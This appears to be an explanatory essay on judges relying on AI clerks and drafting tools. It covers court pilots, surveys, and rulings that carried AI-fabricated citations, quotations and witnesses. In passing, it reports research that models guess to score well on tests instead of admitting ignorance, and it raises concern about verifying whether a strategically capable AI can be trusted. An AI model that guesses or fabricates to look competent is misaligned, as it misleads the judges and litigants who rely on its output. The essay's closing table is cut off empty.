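# Human judges who depend on AI clerks, and whether judgeships reserved for humans keep real authority

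## What would it mean to reserve a judgeship for humans?

A reserved judgeship is a seat on a court that only a human may hold. The idea belongs to a possible future in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems hold rights, sit in public offices or make up most of the voters, and people want humans to keep running some institutions. Reserving judgeships would change little today, because judges are already human. But judges have begun to use AI for legal research, summaries and draft rulings, so today's courts already offer some evidence about whether a human judge who relies on AI would still be deciding the cases.

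On 4 June 2025 a judge in Esquel, a town in the Argentine province of Chubut, convicted a man in a robbery case and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The defence had challenged two central pieces of evidence, security camera footage and an expert's comparison of that footage with the defendant and his car. The judge rejected those objections in point IV of the written ruling. The ruling the judge signed included, just above point IV, a line that a chatbot had evidently produced: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

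In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the local appeal court, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, annulled the ruling and ordered a new trial. Its judges did not know which assistant their colleague had used or what instructions it had received. The stray line tied the chatbot only to point IV, but they thought it probable enough that their colleague had delegated the decision. One of them wrote that they would never have found out without that line. The prosecutors appealed, and on 13 March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that a judge's deliberation is secret and that appeal courts review the reasons a judge gives, whatever tools went into them. It also held that nobody may delegate the power to judge, and that the judge who signs a ruling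 is responsible for the whole text.

So a human held the office and signed, and the law attributes every word to that human. Neither court established whether the human had decided the objections in point IV, or had even read the answer carefully.

### From filings to signature

Following an ordinary ruling through a judge's office shows where an AI system can be used. The details here are American because American courts give clerks a large role and have written a lot about it.

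The parties first file their papers, which include a motion, a reply and exhibits and sometimes run to hundreds of pages. Someone then has to research the law and summarize the facts in the record. Often this is a law clerk, a young lawyer who works for one judge, or a research attorney on the court's staff. The clerk may put the results into a bench memorandum. The *Tribal Court Guide to Judicial Clerkships*, a handbook from the National American Indian Court Judges Association, says this memorandum objectively evaluates the facts, the relevant laws and the parties' arguments.

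*The Bench Memorandum* (2018), a Georgetown Law handout for students, says the clerk is expected to recommend a result in the memo. It also accepts that the clerk may word the legal question to fit that result, asking whether the lower court ruled "correctly" or "incorrectly". The judge may therefore see the clerk's answer in the wording of the question, before reading any of the analysis.

Next the judge decides who wins and on what ground. The judge and clerk may then pass the written reasons back and forth. In Georgetown Law's *In Chambers* (2025), the clerk prepares an outline, the judge comments on it, and the clerk writes the draft. The older 2018 edition also includes the judge's comments on the draft and perhaps a review by a second clerk. Other judges prefer to write alone, and the Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* notes that clerks' duties vary from judge to judge.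 Finally, the judge reviews the text and signs it, and the signature gives it legal force. Some courts also issue a tentative ruling, which the judge may change before it takes effect.

Human clerks may already do the research, the summary, the memo, the first draft of the reasons and part of the review. Only the decision and the signature always stay with the judge, and a clerk's memo that recommends an outcome comes close to making the decision. Lawyers don't consider this scandalous. Molloy, a legal scholar, cites earlier work by Gulati and Posner in which most appellate judges considered doing all their own research and writing a thing of the past. The ideal now is that a clerk should be "an assistant in a decisional process that is truly the judge's", in a line by John Kester that Molloy quotes.

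An AI clerk is an AI system that does this work. In February 2026 the Superior Court of Los Angeles County began piloting one called Learned Hand. The tool can condense hundreds of pages of filings and use samples of a judge's writing to help draft rulings, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). The court requires judges to review and edit any AI draft before it becomes a tentative ruling. Its spokesman compared the tool to the help judges already get from human staff.

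Officials have not described the pilot consistently. The court's executive officer told the news organisation CalMatters that six judges and their research attorneys were using the tool mainly for research, summaries of motions and help with tentative rulings (*California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, LAist). A spokesperson told the same reporter that the testing covered only motions that judges had already decided, though the contract allows live cases. Then in June the supervising civil judge, Lawrence Riff, rejected the idea that judges were drafting orders with generative AI (*LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?*, Daily Journal, 2026). The difference between a tentative ruling and an order may explain some of this inconsistency, but not all of it.

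In Georgetown's sequence, the judge comments on an outline before there is any draft to approve. An AI clerk can supply a finished draft immediately, so the judge may first engage with the case by reading a proposed answer to it. The judge could still decide first and then ask for a draft to match, but starting with the draft is the tempting way to save time. One Los Angeles judge, who spoke to CalMatters anonymously about possible use of the tool on petitions alleging racial bias, feared that courts would take its output as a reference point and "get stuck to that initial analysis". Psychologists call this anchoring, the pull of a first figure, answer or draft on later judgment.

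### Why a fluent draft can contain invented law

An AI clerk runs on a generative language model, which learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. To answer a question, it predicts the next piece of text, adds it to what is already there, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Public chatbots work from these learned patterns. *Updated guidance on AI for judicial office holders*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the British rules, stresses that these chatbots do not draw on authoritative legal databases.

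A legal citation is easy to imitate. It has two names, a year, a volume and a page, always in much the same arrangement, and a model can produce one for a case that does not exist. Such output is usually called a hallucination, which the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), the official guidance for judges in England and Wales, defines as incorrect or misleading results.

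In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace hallucination to two causes. When nothing in the training data lets a model separate true statements from false ones that look alike, it will, statistically, produce some false ones. Developers then score models on tests that give credit for right answers but none for admitting ignorance, so a model does better by guessing, like a student in an exam with no penalty for mistakes. Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main tests are scored. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews explanations of hallucination, including a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid it on every possible input. The review also cites evidence that models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

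Many systems now search the web or a database before they answer, which gives them real documents to work from. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026) still treats hallucination as a central reliability risk, and adds that users struggle to detect it when a model sounds confident or when they lack expertise in the subject. A judge has that expertise, at least in law, and anyone can catch an invented case by looking up the citation. Errors of omission are harder to catch. If the draft leaves out a controlling precedent, even a careful reader can't tell from the draft alone, so the judge has to repeat some of the clerk's research to find the gap.

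### Where the idea of human-only seats comes from

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe a problem that reserving judgeships for humans might help to solve. They consider machine minds that have experiences, desires and moral status of their own, though they do not claim that such minds exist now. If such minds did exist, a small population of them could outnumber humanity within a fraction of a human lifetime, because software can be copied quickly and cheaply wherever there is hardware to run it. Ordinary democratic principles would then entitle the digital majority to political control, including over property rights and welfare payments.

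A universal basic income, for example, could fail humans even if digital minds bear them no malice. If every digital mind has the same claim to the stipend as every person, the equal share falls toward what a digital mind needs to keep running, which may be far less than a human needs for food.

Shulman and Bostrom think humans and digital minds could both do very well out of a compromise, because such a world would be so wealthy that even a tiny share would leave humans rich. The hard part is making the compromise last. They ask what institutions could protect humans indefinitely when capable machines outnumber and outpace them. One of their suggestions is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement.

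In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a later list of theses offered "very tentatively", Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that support any cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the production. They also imagine AI systems that enforce constitutions and minority rights, and that are copied exactly to keep their commitments fixed. They note that exact copying could also make a tyranny permanent.

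Neither work proposes a court seat that only a human may hold, and the guardians they describe are mostly machines. The reserved judgeship extends their question, and the case for it is fairly intuitive. If a digital majority writes the laws, humans might at least want some say in how courts interpret them.

Reserving a judgeship for humans would also need a moral defence. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of, and they warn that privileges for one's own kind have an ugly history. A bar on AI judges looks like such a privilege. But they accept that equal status need not mean equal treatment in every respect, and they compare special protection for humans to the protection societies already give vulnerable minorities. This reasoning could justify a few reserved seats more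 easily than a bench that excludes AI altogether.

### A human in the seat, and a human doing the work

Suppose a future constitution reserves three of the nine seats on a supreme court for humans. Each morning an AI clerk gives these judges finished opinions, with the research done and the reasons written in their own style. They skim the opinions and sign them. This doesn't violate the constitution, because it sets rules for who may hold the office but not for what the holder must do.

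A rule of the other kind would reserve a function, meaning an act that a human must perform. Quebec's courts adopted something close to this in 2026. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) reports that their guidelines leave assessing the evidence, deciding the outcome and drafting the reasons to judges. Either kind of rule can exist without the other. For example, a court could admit AI judges and still insist that only a human may send a person to prison.

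Reserving the work of judging for humans is harder than reserving the office, because compliance is much harder to check. Anyone can verify that a judge is human. Directives in Chubut already barred judges from delegating decisions to automated systems and required human review, but the appeal judges learned of a possible breach only because the judge had failed to delete one line.

The economics of organisations distinguishes formal authority, the legal right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Judges who rely on AI clerks may be losing real authority while keeping formal authority, a change called hollowing. From outside, the office may look just as it did before, because the judge still signs the decisions.

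A rough way to test for hollowing is to imagine giving the judge the same case with a draft that reaches the opposite result. If the judge would sign that one too, the draft is determining the outcome. In a close case, a conscientious judge might find either draft acceptable, so one odd result proves little. The pattern over many cases is what matters, especially in cases where the draft is wrong. Even when the draft determines the outcome, control does not always pass to the AI system. The company that built the system may hold it, or the officials who chose the system and wrote its instructions.

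A judge can agree with an AI clerk without having lost authority. Deferring to a clerk that is more likely to be right is justified if the judge has some way of knowing that the clerk deserves it, and overruling good advice just to prove a point would help nobody. But Bostrom and Shulman observe that even when an AI is trustworthy, humans may find it difficult to verify this, especially if the system is capable of sophisticated strategic thinking. This problem is more serious for a reserved judgeship than for a judge in Los Angeles today, because the seat exists to protect humans in disputes with a society run largely by AI systems, and its holder would be relying on one of those systems to explain what the dispute is about.

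## How much do judges use AI for research and drafting?

Judges can lose real authority to AI clerks only if they use them, so it matters how many do. The most reliable figures come from a survey of American federal judges. Most who responded had tried AI in their work, but fewer than a quarter used it every week, and almost none said it drafted their rulings.

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) ran that survey from Northwestern University in December 2025 and reported it in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. They listed 1,738 serving federal judges, leaving out the Supreme Court, and emailed a random sample of 502, taking the same proportion of judges from each type of court. They received 112 replies. Random sampling is a strength because judges who volunteer to talk about AI are probably the ones who like it.

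Of the 112 judges, 38.4% had never used any of the twelve listed tools at work. Another 19.6% used one rarely, 19.6% monthly and 22.4% weekly or daily. The judges tended to use products made for lawyers. The AI research features of Westlaw, a legal database, had the most users (38.4%), ahead of ChatGPT (28.6%).

The judges also ticked the tasks for which they used AI, and 110 of them answered this question:

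| Task | Share | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% | 33 |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% | 17 |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3% | 8 |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% | 5 |
| Editing orders, opinions and other filed documents | 2.7% | 3 |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other filed documents | 1.8% | 2 |
| Making decisions | 1.8% | 2 |

Two judges in the survey said they use AI to "make decisions", but Jaitley and colleagues don't report what kind of decisions these are. They could be rulings or scheduling matters. The paper's broader "decision making" category covers 10.9% of the judges, but it includes anyone who used AI to prepare questions for a hearing, so it doesn't measure how many judges let AI decide.

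The survey had no question about whether judges decide a case before or after reading an AI draft, so its results combine the two groups. That order probably matters more to whether judges keep real authority than the overall rate of use does.

### Judges who did not answer, or did not know

Of the 502 judges sampled, 390, more than three-quarters, never replied. The margin of error that Jaitley and colleagues give, about nine points either way, covers only random sampling error. If none of the judges who didn't reply used AI weekly, the true share among the 502 would be about 5% instead of 22%. That assumption is extreme, and the true share could just as well be higher than 22%.

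Bankruptcy judges had the highest response rate and also reported the most weekly or daily use (32.2%, against 13.9% for district judges), so they pull the average up. But weighting bankruptcy, magistrate and district judges by their actual numbers lowers the combined figure for those three groups by only about one percentage point. A bigger problem is that only six appeals court judges answered, since a supreme court with reserved seats would be more like an appeals court than a bankruptcy court.

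Judges also had reasons to be discreet. The Senate Judiciary Committee had recently criticised two federal judges over court documents containing AI errors, and one respondent wrote that they would seriously consider resigning if they published an opinion with invented citations. The researchers promised confidentiality but collected email addresses. When asked about tasks, 51% of judges said they did not use AI in their work at all, although only 38.4% had said they never used any of the listed tools. Fifteen judges account for this gap, and three of them had earlier reported weekly use. They may have answered carelessly, or they may not think of a feature inside Westlaw as AI.

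A judge can truthfully report never using AI and still rule on the basis of a memo that a clerk wrote with it. When Jaitley and colleagues asked judges about the other people in their chambers, 39.8% said that these staff used AI for legal research. Some judges wrote that they did not know whether their staff used it. About a quarter of judges had no official policy on AI and a fifth formally prohibited it, though one judge in that fifth still let clerks use it for research on Westlaw. One judge never used AI but had a spouse who did and passed on the findings.

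Most American judges sit in state courts, where use may be more common and less official. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (August 2026) reported that about half of the judges and law clerks in its survey used AI for legal research. The survey covered only 116 people in various court jobs, so "half" may rest on at most a few dozen answers, and the institute's parent company sells legal AI. A large majority of respondents used AI in some way at work, mostly public chatbots such as ChatGPT, but more than seven in ten said their court had not built AI into its operations and did not plan to within a year.

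LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025) reported on the previous year's survey in the same series, in which 17% of 443 respondents said their court was using generative AI. That question was about the court's use rather than the respondent's own, so comparing the two surveys can't show how fast personal use is growing.

### The Learned Hand pilots in California

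Courts in Los Angeles and Riverside are trying Learned Hand, a commercial AI clerk built for judges. LAist reported that the Los Angeles contract costs roughly $314,000 and the Riverside agreement $10,000. The Los Angeles pilot includes six judges, about 1% of the court's nearly 600 judicial officers. In Riverside, seven attorneys who work on civil and probate cases use the tool, mainly to draft research memos for judges. The Riverside court's chief executive said they were not using it for tentative rulings.

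A user uploads the papers in a case to Learned Hand's tool, which returns research, analysis and drafts suited to the type of motion, with links back to the case file. The tool combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In its launch announcement, the company listed the Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states among its users. It told CalMatters that it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results by May 2026.

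The tool uses a judge's past writing to match the judge's style. This saves editing, but it also removes warning signs like the one in Chubut, where the judge left in a line that no judge would write. When a draft sounds like the judge reading it, the parties will find it harder to notice that a machine wrote it, and the judge may find it harder to treat it as somebody else's argument.

Court officials have given different answers about whether the tool drafts rulings. The March launch announcement included a promise of "drafting assistance" for judges preparing cases, but in it the court's executive officer, David Slayton, limited any use of AI to "administrative or research support". On 6 April, Wu (2026), in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, reported that Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge who was testing the tool, used AI to help draft rulings and orders. Three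 days later the supervising civil judge, Riff (2026), wrote in *No 'Horror' here* that the tool "might, someday" help with first drafts.

Slayton then mentioned tentative rulings in May, and Riff issued a denial in June in an interview with Kabateck and Karnikian (2026) for *Not if, but when*. In September, a letter by Riff (2026), *Los Angeles Superior Court*, gave the court's public position that it was evaluating AI as a research tool and that human judges would always make the decisions.

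Most of these statements could be true if judges are producing drafts only in tests on motions already decided, as the court's spokesperson maintained. The spokesperson also said the court was months or years away from implementing such a tool. That account doesn't fit well with the launch announcement, which mentioned cases currently before judges. It also doesn't fit well with Jessner's statement to Wu that she asks the tool for the controlling authorities on a subject when she needs to know them, which sounds like live research.

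People with cases in these courts can't say how much judges use AI either. Both courts refused to tell CalMatters whether parties knew about any testing on their cases, and both require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida trial court, was more open, telling Wu that his court tests AI on both old and active cases.

The Los Angeles contract also allows the tool to work in criminal cases, on motions to suppress evidence and motions for relief after conviction. Rulings on these motions can decide whether someone stays in prison. At a lunch for judges in March, the two judges who lead the criminal courts said the tool could also prepare tentative decisions on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. Slayton and the company's founder, Shlomo Klapper,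 denied any plan to do this. A spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits it but said no such work had begun.

Emails that CalMatters obtained from Riverside show how such an expansion might happen. Klapper proposed starting with one common civil motion and expanding quickly after that. For criminal cases, the court suggested that the company focus on those "with the largest paper records", such as death penalty petitions and parole revocations. That makes sense as a way to save labour, but a judge is least able to check a summary against the original when the file is that large, and an omission in these cases could do the most harm.

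### Reading the file

Judges' accounts of their own habits are better evidence of how AI affects each stage of a ruling than surveys, which mostly count users. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the Northwestern survey, has been unusually open about his. Before a hearing, he gives the filings to an AI tool and has it produce a timeline and a list of the parties' claims. He told Wu that a law clerk would need 30 minutes to an hour for the timeline alone. *Judging AI* (2025) describes a voting-rights trial with thousands of pages of evidence, the kind of case that makes such a tool attractive.

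Rodriguez also told Wu that in a hypothetical age discrimination case, he would upload everything and ask the tool to identify any statements that appear discriminatory. This is useful if the tool finds a remark on page 900 that a tired reader would have missed. But if it overlooks a remark, its list will still look complete, and only someone who reads the transcripts will find out. One judge in the Northwestern survey had heard of a worse failure from a colleague, whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who had never testified.

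Christopher McNall, a judge in the United Kingdom's tax tribunal, said in a 2025 ruling that he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise the documents. The case, *VP Evans and others v HMRC*, was a procedural dispute over disclosure that he decided without a hearing. He treated the summaries as a first draft, checked them, and did no legal research with AI. He considered the case suitable for AI partly because he did not have to decide whether a witness was honest. That made his use of AI fairly easy to reveal, and judges who use it in harder cases may have less reason to volunteer the fact.

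Governments now want to extend this help to serious criminal cases. Scottish Legal News, in *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*, describes a planned pilot in which AI would analyse case material, do legal research and identify cases that are ready for trial.

### Research and hearings

Legal research is the most common use among federal judges, but some early adopters avoid it. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* summarises hour-long interviews with 13 early adopters in ten states, held in October and November 2025. The interviewers chose judges who already used AI, so their answers illustrate possible uses rather than typical practice. According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, the 13 judges mostly used AI for low-risk work such as speeches, training materials and meeting notes.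 Several did no legal research with it because checking the answers took as much time as the tool saved.

Other judges compared AI to an intern and only gave it questions whose general answer they already knew. This is a sensible safeguard, and it would count as justified deference, since a judge who knows the field has some basis for telling good advice from bad. But it also limits what AI can contribute, and it would be little help to a judge in a post reserved for humans who faces a dispute about an economy or a technology that no human fully understands.

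For *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen held three focus groups with 12 British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court. The Law Gazette dates the sessions to January 2025. One judge had asked an AI system a legal question they already knew the answer to. The system found the right case and borrowed its language, but stated the opposite of what the court had decided. A link to the source would not have exposed the mistake, because the case was real, so a judge would have had to know the case or read it to notice.

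Another participant worried that judges who read only an AI system's account of the case papers or precedents would never come across the things that don't fit, which people find when they browse the sources themselves. These conversations took place almost two years ago, and the tools have improved a lot since then. But better tools wouldn't remove this worry, because it is about which documents the judge opens.

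India's government told parliament in July 2026 that it was piloting an AI research assistant for judges, according to *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026), an IANS news report. A second tool helps judges dictate their orders and judgments.

Judges also use AI before and during hearings. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reported that Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, researched a question with an AI tool in the middle of a hearing. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, asks AI which questions to put to the parties in technical cases. She told the ABA Journal, for *How do judges use generative AI*, that some of the suggestions are junk but that weighing them helps her think. Rodriguez does something similar to find weak points in a plaintiff's argument. Using AI to suggest questions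 seems among the least threatening to judges' authority of the uses they have described, because the lawyers answer in open court and the judge hears them, though there is a risk that nobody thinks to ask an important question.

### Deciding and writing

All 13 of the American early adopters insisted that judges must remain "the deciders". Rodriguez, Patterson and Jessner also told Wu that they did not rely on AI to decide how to rule. These statements are good evidence of what judges think they should do, and there is no reason to doubt their sincerity. But people sometimes misjudge what influenced them, and nobody in these studies watched a judge at work or compared rulings made with and without AI.

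The British focus groups suggest that the line between assistance and judgment is less firm than it sounds. Most of the judges called the final judgment on a case a human task. Yet one was certain that AI could save 10% of their time by reading the paperwork, summarizing it briefly and suggesting the right answer, as a bench memo does when it recommends a result. That judge may well have had minor applications in mind. Others were happy to let AI resolve small claims outright, but not to give it any part in sending people to prison or removing children from their parents.

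Views on help with drafting varied with the level of the court. Supreme Court justices said that they write their own judgments and use their assistants' research only to find the cases and documents. One of them remarked, to laughter, that a person could now ask a machine to write in the judge's style. Solovey and colleagues thought help with drafting might make more sense in the lower courts, which are busier. But trial judges also have to find the facts, often by working out who is telling the truth, and the county court judge was firm that humans should do this. Appeal judges, who work from facts another court has already found, regarded setting them out as tedious. One wanted AI to write the three-quarters of a judgment that covers facts, statutes, earlier cases and arguments, leaving the judge to add the decision.

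That division of labour would be less clean in practice. A statement of the arguments can make one side look stronger, and a summary of the earlier cases can leave out the one that supports the other side. The judge who adds the last quarter would be relying on how the other three-quarters presented the case.

American judges who draft with AI describe two ways of working. Rodriguez sometimes has AI write the ruling, but only after he has reached a decision and only in areas of law he knows particularly well. Some of the 13 early adopters also said they had tried drafting opinions this way. Patterson compared starting from scratch with starting from an AI draft, to which a judge can add facts, case law and findings. He too says the judge decides. *AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025), a guide by a Louisiana appeals judge, describes how the judge and the tool can develop a draft over several rounds.

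If the judge decides before seeing the draft, as Rodriguez describes, the draft can't anchor the outcome. It could still affect the reasons, which matter to later courts even when the result is the same. Some judges also change their minds when they try to write an opinion and find that the reasoning doesn't work, and a fluent AI draft may hide the flaw from them.

Courts in Brazil and China have built AI drafting tools into their own systems. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court launched MARIA in December 2024 to draft summaries of judges' votes and the reports that set out the background of certain appeals. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice launched Logos in February 2025 to help prepare reports and analyse whether an appeal meets the conditions for a hearing. In China, the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court introduced a system in June 2024 that assists with a case from filing to the written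 judgment. A court-wide tool can change judges' habits faster than a chatbot used by an individual judge, because the draft arrives as part of the ordinary workflow. How much these tools shape rulings depends on how often judges keep the drafted text, which can't be determined from launch dates.

### Checking the work

Every account of judges using AI carefully includes a promise to check its output. For example, Goddard and her clerks use AI to check their own orders for invented cases before sending them out. This is worth doing, but it doesn't catch what an order wrongly leaves out.

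Checking AI output also takes up some of the time that AI is meant to save. Judges and law clerks surveyed by the Thomson Reuters Institute expected AI to save them just over two hours a week in 2026 and about eight hours a week within five years. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of the British evidence, found that evaluations in this field generally rely on self-reported savings like these. It found no study of what happened to the people whose cases went through an AI-assisted process in the UK justice system.

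To save eight hours, a full working day, judges will have to find many tasks that need little checking, have better tools, or check less. The pressure will be greatest where AI fills a vacancy. One state judge told the institute that the court could no longer fund a law clerk, so the judge now used a combination of AI tools to transcribe hearings and compare what was said with the law. That judge has no clerk to catch the tools' mistakes.

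## How did AI errors get into signed rulings?

AI errors can get into rulings even when a judge has law clerks. In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges issued rulings full of errors after members of their staff used AI, although both judges had clerks and a review procedure. The Senate Judiciary Committee criticised the judges, and its chairman, Charles Grassley, demanded explanations. The judges' replies are unusually direct evidence of how such errors get through.

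### Two drafts that skipped review

Shareholders of the drug company CorMedix accused it of lying about one of its products in a lawsuit before Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey. The company asked him to dismiss the case, and on 30 June 2025 his court issued an opinion refusing. On 22 July the company's lawyers sent him a list of errors. Grassley (2025) wrote in a letter to Neals that the opinion attributed two quotations to the defendants that nobody had accused them of saying, including a claim to have "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". The lawsuit was about what the company had told the public, so these quotations amounted to invented evidence. Other quotations did not appear in the court decisions cited for them, and the opinion said that courts had let certain lawsuits go ahead when they had dismissed them. Earlier that month, lawyers in a separate case had complained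 of "pervasive and material inaccuracies" in the opinion, according to Boing Boing's *Smell of AI on judge's opinion with made-up citations* (2025).

Neals (2025) explained in October that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, without permission and without telling anyone. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including a software check of the citations, but this early draft went onto the docket, the court's public record of the case, without that review. Neals took it down the day after the lawyers wrote. He also put his verbal ban on generative AI in writing and strengthened the review procedure. In August he issued a new opinion that again refused to dismiss the case.

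The second judge, Henry Wingate of Mississippi, issued an order on 20 July 2025 that temporarily paused a state law against diversity programs in public schools. Grassley (2025) listed its faults in a separate letter to Wingate. The order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not in the case, misquoted the statute, made factual claims that the record did not support, and relied on declarations from four people who do not appear in the file. The defendants pointed out errors within two days, and Wingate replaced the order the next day. They asked him to explain what had happened and to keep the original on the docket, but he refused and called the mistakes "clerical". A month later, in another of Wingate's cases, a magistrate judge made a lawyer explain under oath how non-existent authorities had got into a brief. Grassley thought judges should meet at least the standard they set for lawyers.

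Wingate (2025) eventually explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together information from the docket, and that an early draft had gone out without the usual review. He wrote that by "clerical" he had meant that nobody confirmed certain facts, not that the core legal reasoning was wrong. A second law clerk now reviews every draft independently before Wingate sees it, and his staff print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft.

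Printing the cases would not have exposed the errors in his own order. Grassley's list contains no invented case, and real cases can't show that a witness doesn't exist. The second clerk could catch that by comparing the draft with the file. Neals's written ban has a similar weakness, since his intern broke a ban that already existed, but it may still help with new staff. Allison Goddard, the California magistrate judge, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* that students who learned to write with generative AI may arrive in chambers thinking it is fine there too. A complete ban on AI would be hard to keep. Both judges noted that their citation-checking software contains AI, which is why their clerks have to verify its work.

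The two letters are weaker evidence than they first appear. The judges sent them to the same official a day apart and described the failure in nearly identical sentences, including one saying that the draft "should have never been docketed". Neither judge said who posted the draft or whether he had read it.

The judges also didn't say whether they had made up their minds before the drafting began. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge, says in the ABA Journal article *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?* that most judges discuss each issue with the clerk first, so the clerk knows how the judge wants to rule. If Neals did this, the false quotations were bad support for a decision he had already made, which would explain why he reached the same result in August. But he might also have reached it again because the first draft had anchored him. Both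 explanations fit the repeated result, so it doesn't show whether the judge or the draft determined the outcome.

### Errors that came in through the parties' lawyers

AI errors can reach a ruling even when the judge's staff don't use AI. American trial judges often ask the winning side to write a proposed order, or copy passages from its brief, and any fabrications from the lawyer's AI tool can end up in the ruling.

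A Georgia divorce shows how this can happen. A husband told the court he could not find his wife, who had moved to Texas, and obtained the divorce after giving notice only by publication. She later asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he hadn't looked hard enough. The trial court refused, in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the Georgia Court of Appeals traced both to a filing by the husband's lawyer that cited seven cases, none of which seems to be real (Watkins, 2025). The lawyer also appeared to have prepared the order.

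The wife pointed out the two fake cases on appeal. The husband's lawyer did not address this and submitted a brief in which 11 of 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. The lawyer cited one of the invented cases to support a request that the wife pay the husband's legal fees. The appeal court vacated the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing, and fined the lawyer $2,500, the maximum allowed. It made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the fake cases into the order, and could only speculate that AI had written the brief.

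The fake cases also saved the wife's appeal. She had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one a Georgia appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge got the facts and the law right. Watkins held that citations to non-existent cases overcame this presumption because the defect was visible in the order itself, so an equally wrong order that cited real cases might well have survived.

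A more recent case from Fresno, California, is harder to excuse. A mother wanted a protective order to keep her son's father away from him, and the father's lawyer cited a fictitious case in a brief. Her lawyers told the trial judge that the case was fictitious before she ruled, but she relied on it anyway. In May 2026 the California Court of Appeal reversed her decision and sent the matter to a different judge. According to the extracts in Reason's *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer*, the trial judge had copied that part of the brief word for word, including a spacing mistake, and changed only "Bethany" to "Mother".

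The copied passage also misread California's statute, an error that mattered at least as much. The statute lists four kinds of abuse, any one of which is enough. The brief, and then the ruling, treated one of them, a reasonable fear of imminent serious injury, as a requirement in every case. A mother with good evidence of another kind could lose because of that misreading, even if every cited case were real.

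In a third case, a dispute between former domestic partners in California, a trial court again relied on invented case law. The losing side did not raise the problem until its second attempt to revive a failed appeal. *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap*, an article by the law firm AALRR, describes how the winner's lawyer insisted that the cases were legitimate, blamed the other side's research skills, and corrected one fictitious citation with another.

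In *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*, Mixon (2026) wrote that news of a judge signing such an order made him think of all the proposed findings, agreed judgments and routine motions he had reviewed. As a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, he is well placed to know how much of this text passes through a court.

### Quebec and India

In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec Superior Court judgment worth more than $120 million, in a commercial fraud case, cited precedents that do not exist. The defendants are appealing, and they allege that the fake material includes Supreme Court of Canada decisions, according to National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?*. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI, although Lee treats it as fact. It is at least plausible, since the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026)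 acknowledges that by 2024 several of its judges were using AI tools on their own, without court supervision. The episode added urgency to the guidelines that Quebec's courts issued in September, as CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reported.

In a property dispute in India, a trial court in Andhra Pradesh appointed a lawyer to record the physical features of a site, and the defendants objected to the lawyer's report. The court dismissed their objections in August 2025, relying on four earlier judgments. The defendants told the state's High Court that all four were fake. The High Court concluded that AI had generated them and added a word of caution, but it upheld the order on the merits. It accepted that the junior judge had made the mistake in good faith, according to *Use of AI-Generated Non-Existent Judgments Amounts to Judicial Misconduct*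 (Nidhi, 2026).

The Supreme Court of India took a much harsher view in *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026). On 27 February it said that basing a decision on fake judgments is misconduct, "not an error in the decision making." It temporarily barred the trial court from acting on the disputed report and asked the government's senior lawyers and the Bar Council to respond. Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents* reports that a month later the same two judges called the spread of invented judgments a worldwide problem of epidemic proportions.

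In the Indian case, the High Court asked whether the trial court's result was right, while the Supreme Court was concerned with how the trial court had reached it. The Supreme Court's question matters more for a judge's real authority, because a draft can determine a correct result as easily as a wrong one.

### Where the errors came from and who found them

| Case | Who introduced the error | Where checking failed | Who found it |
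|---|---|---|---|
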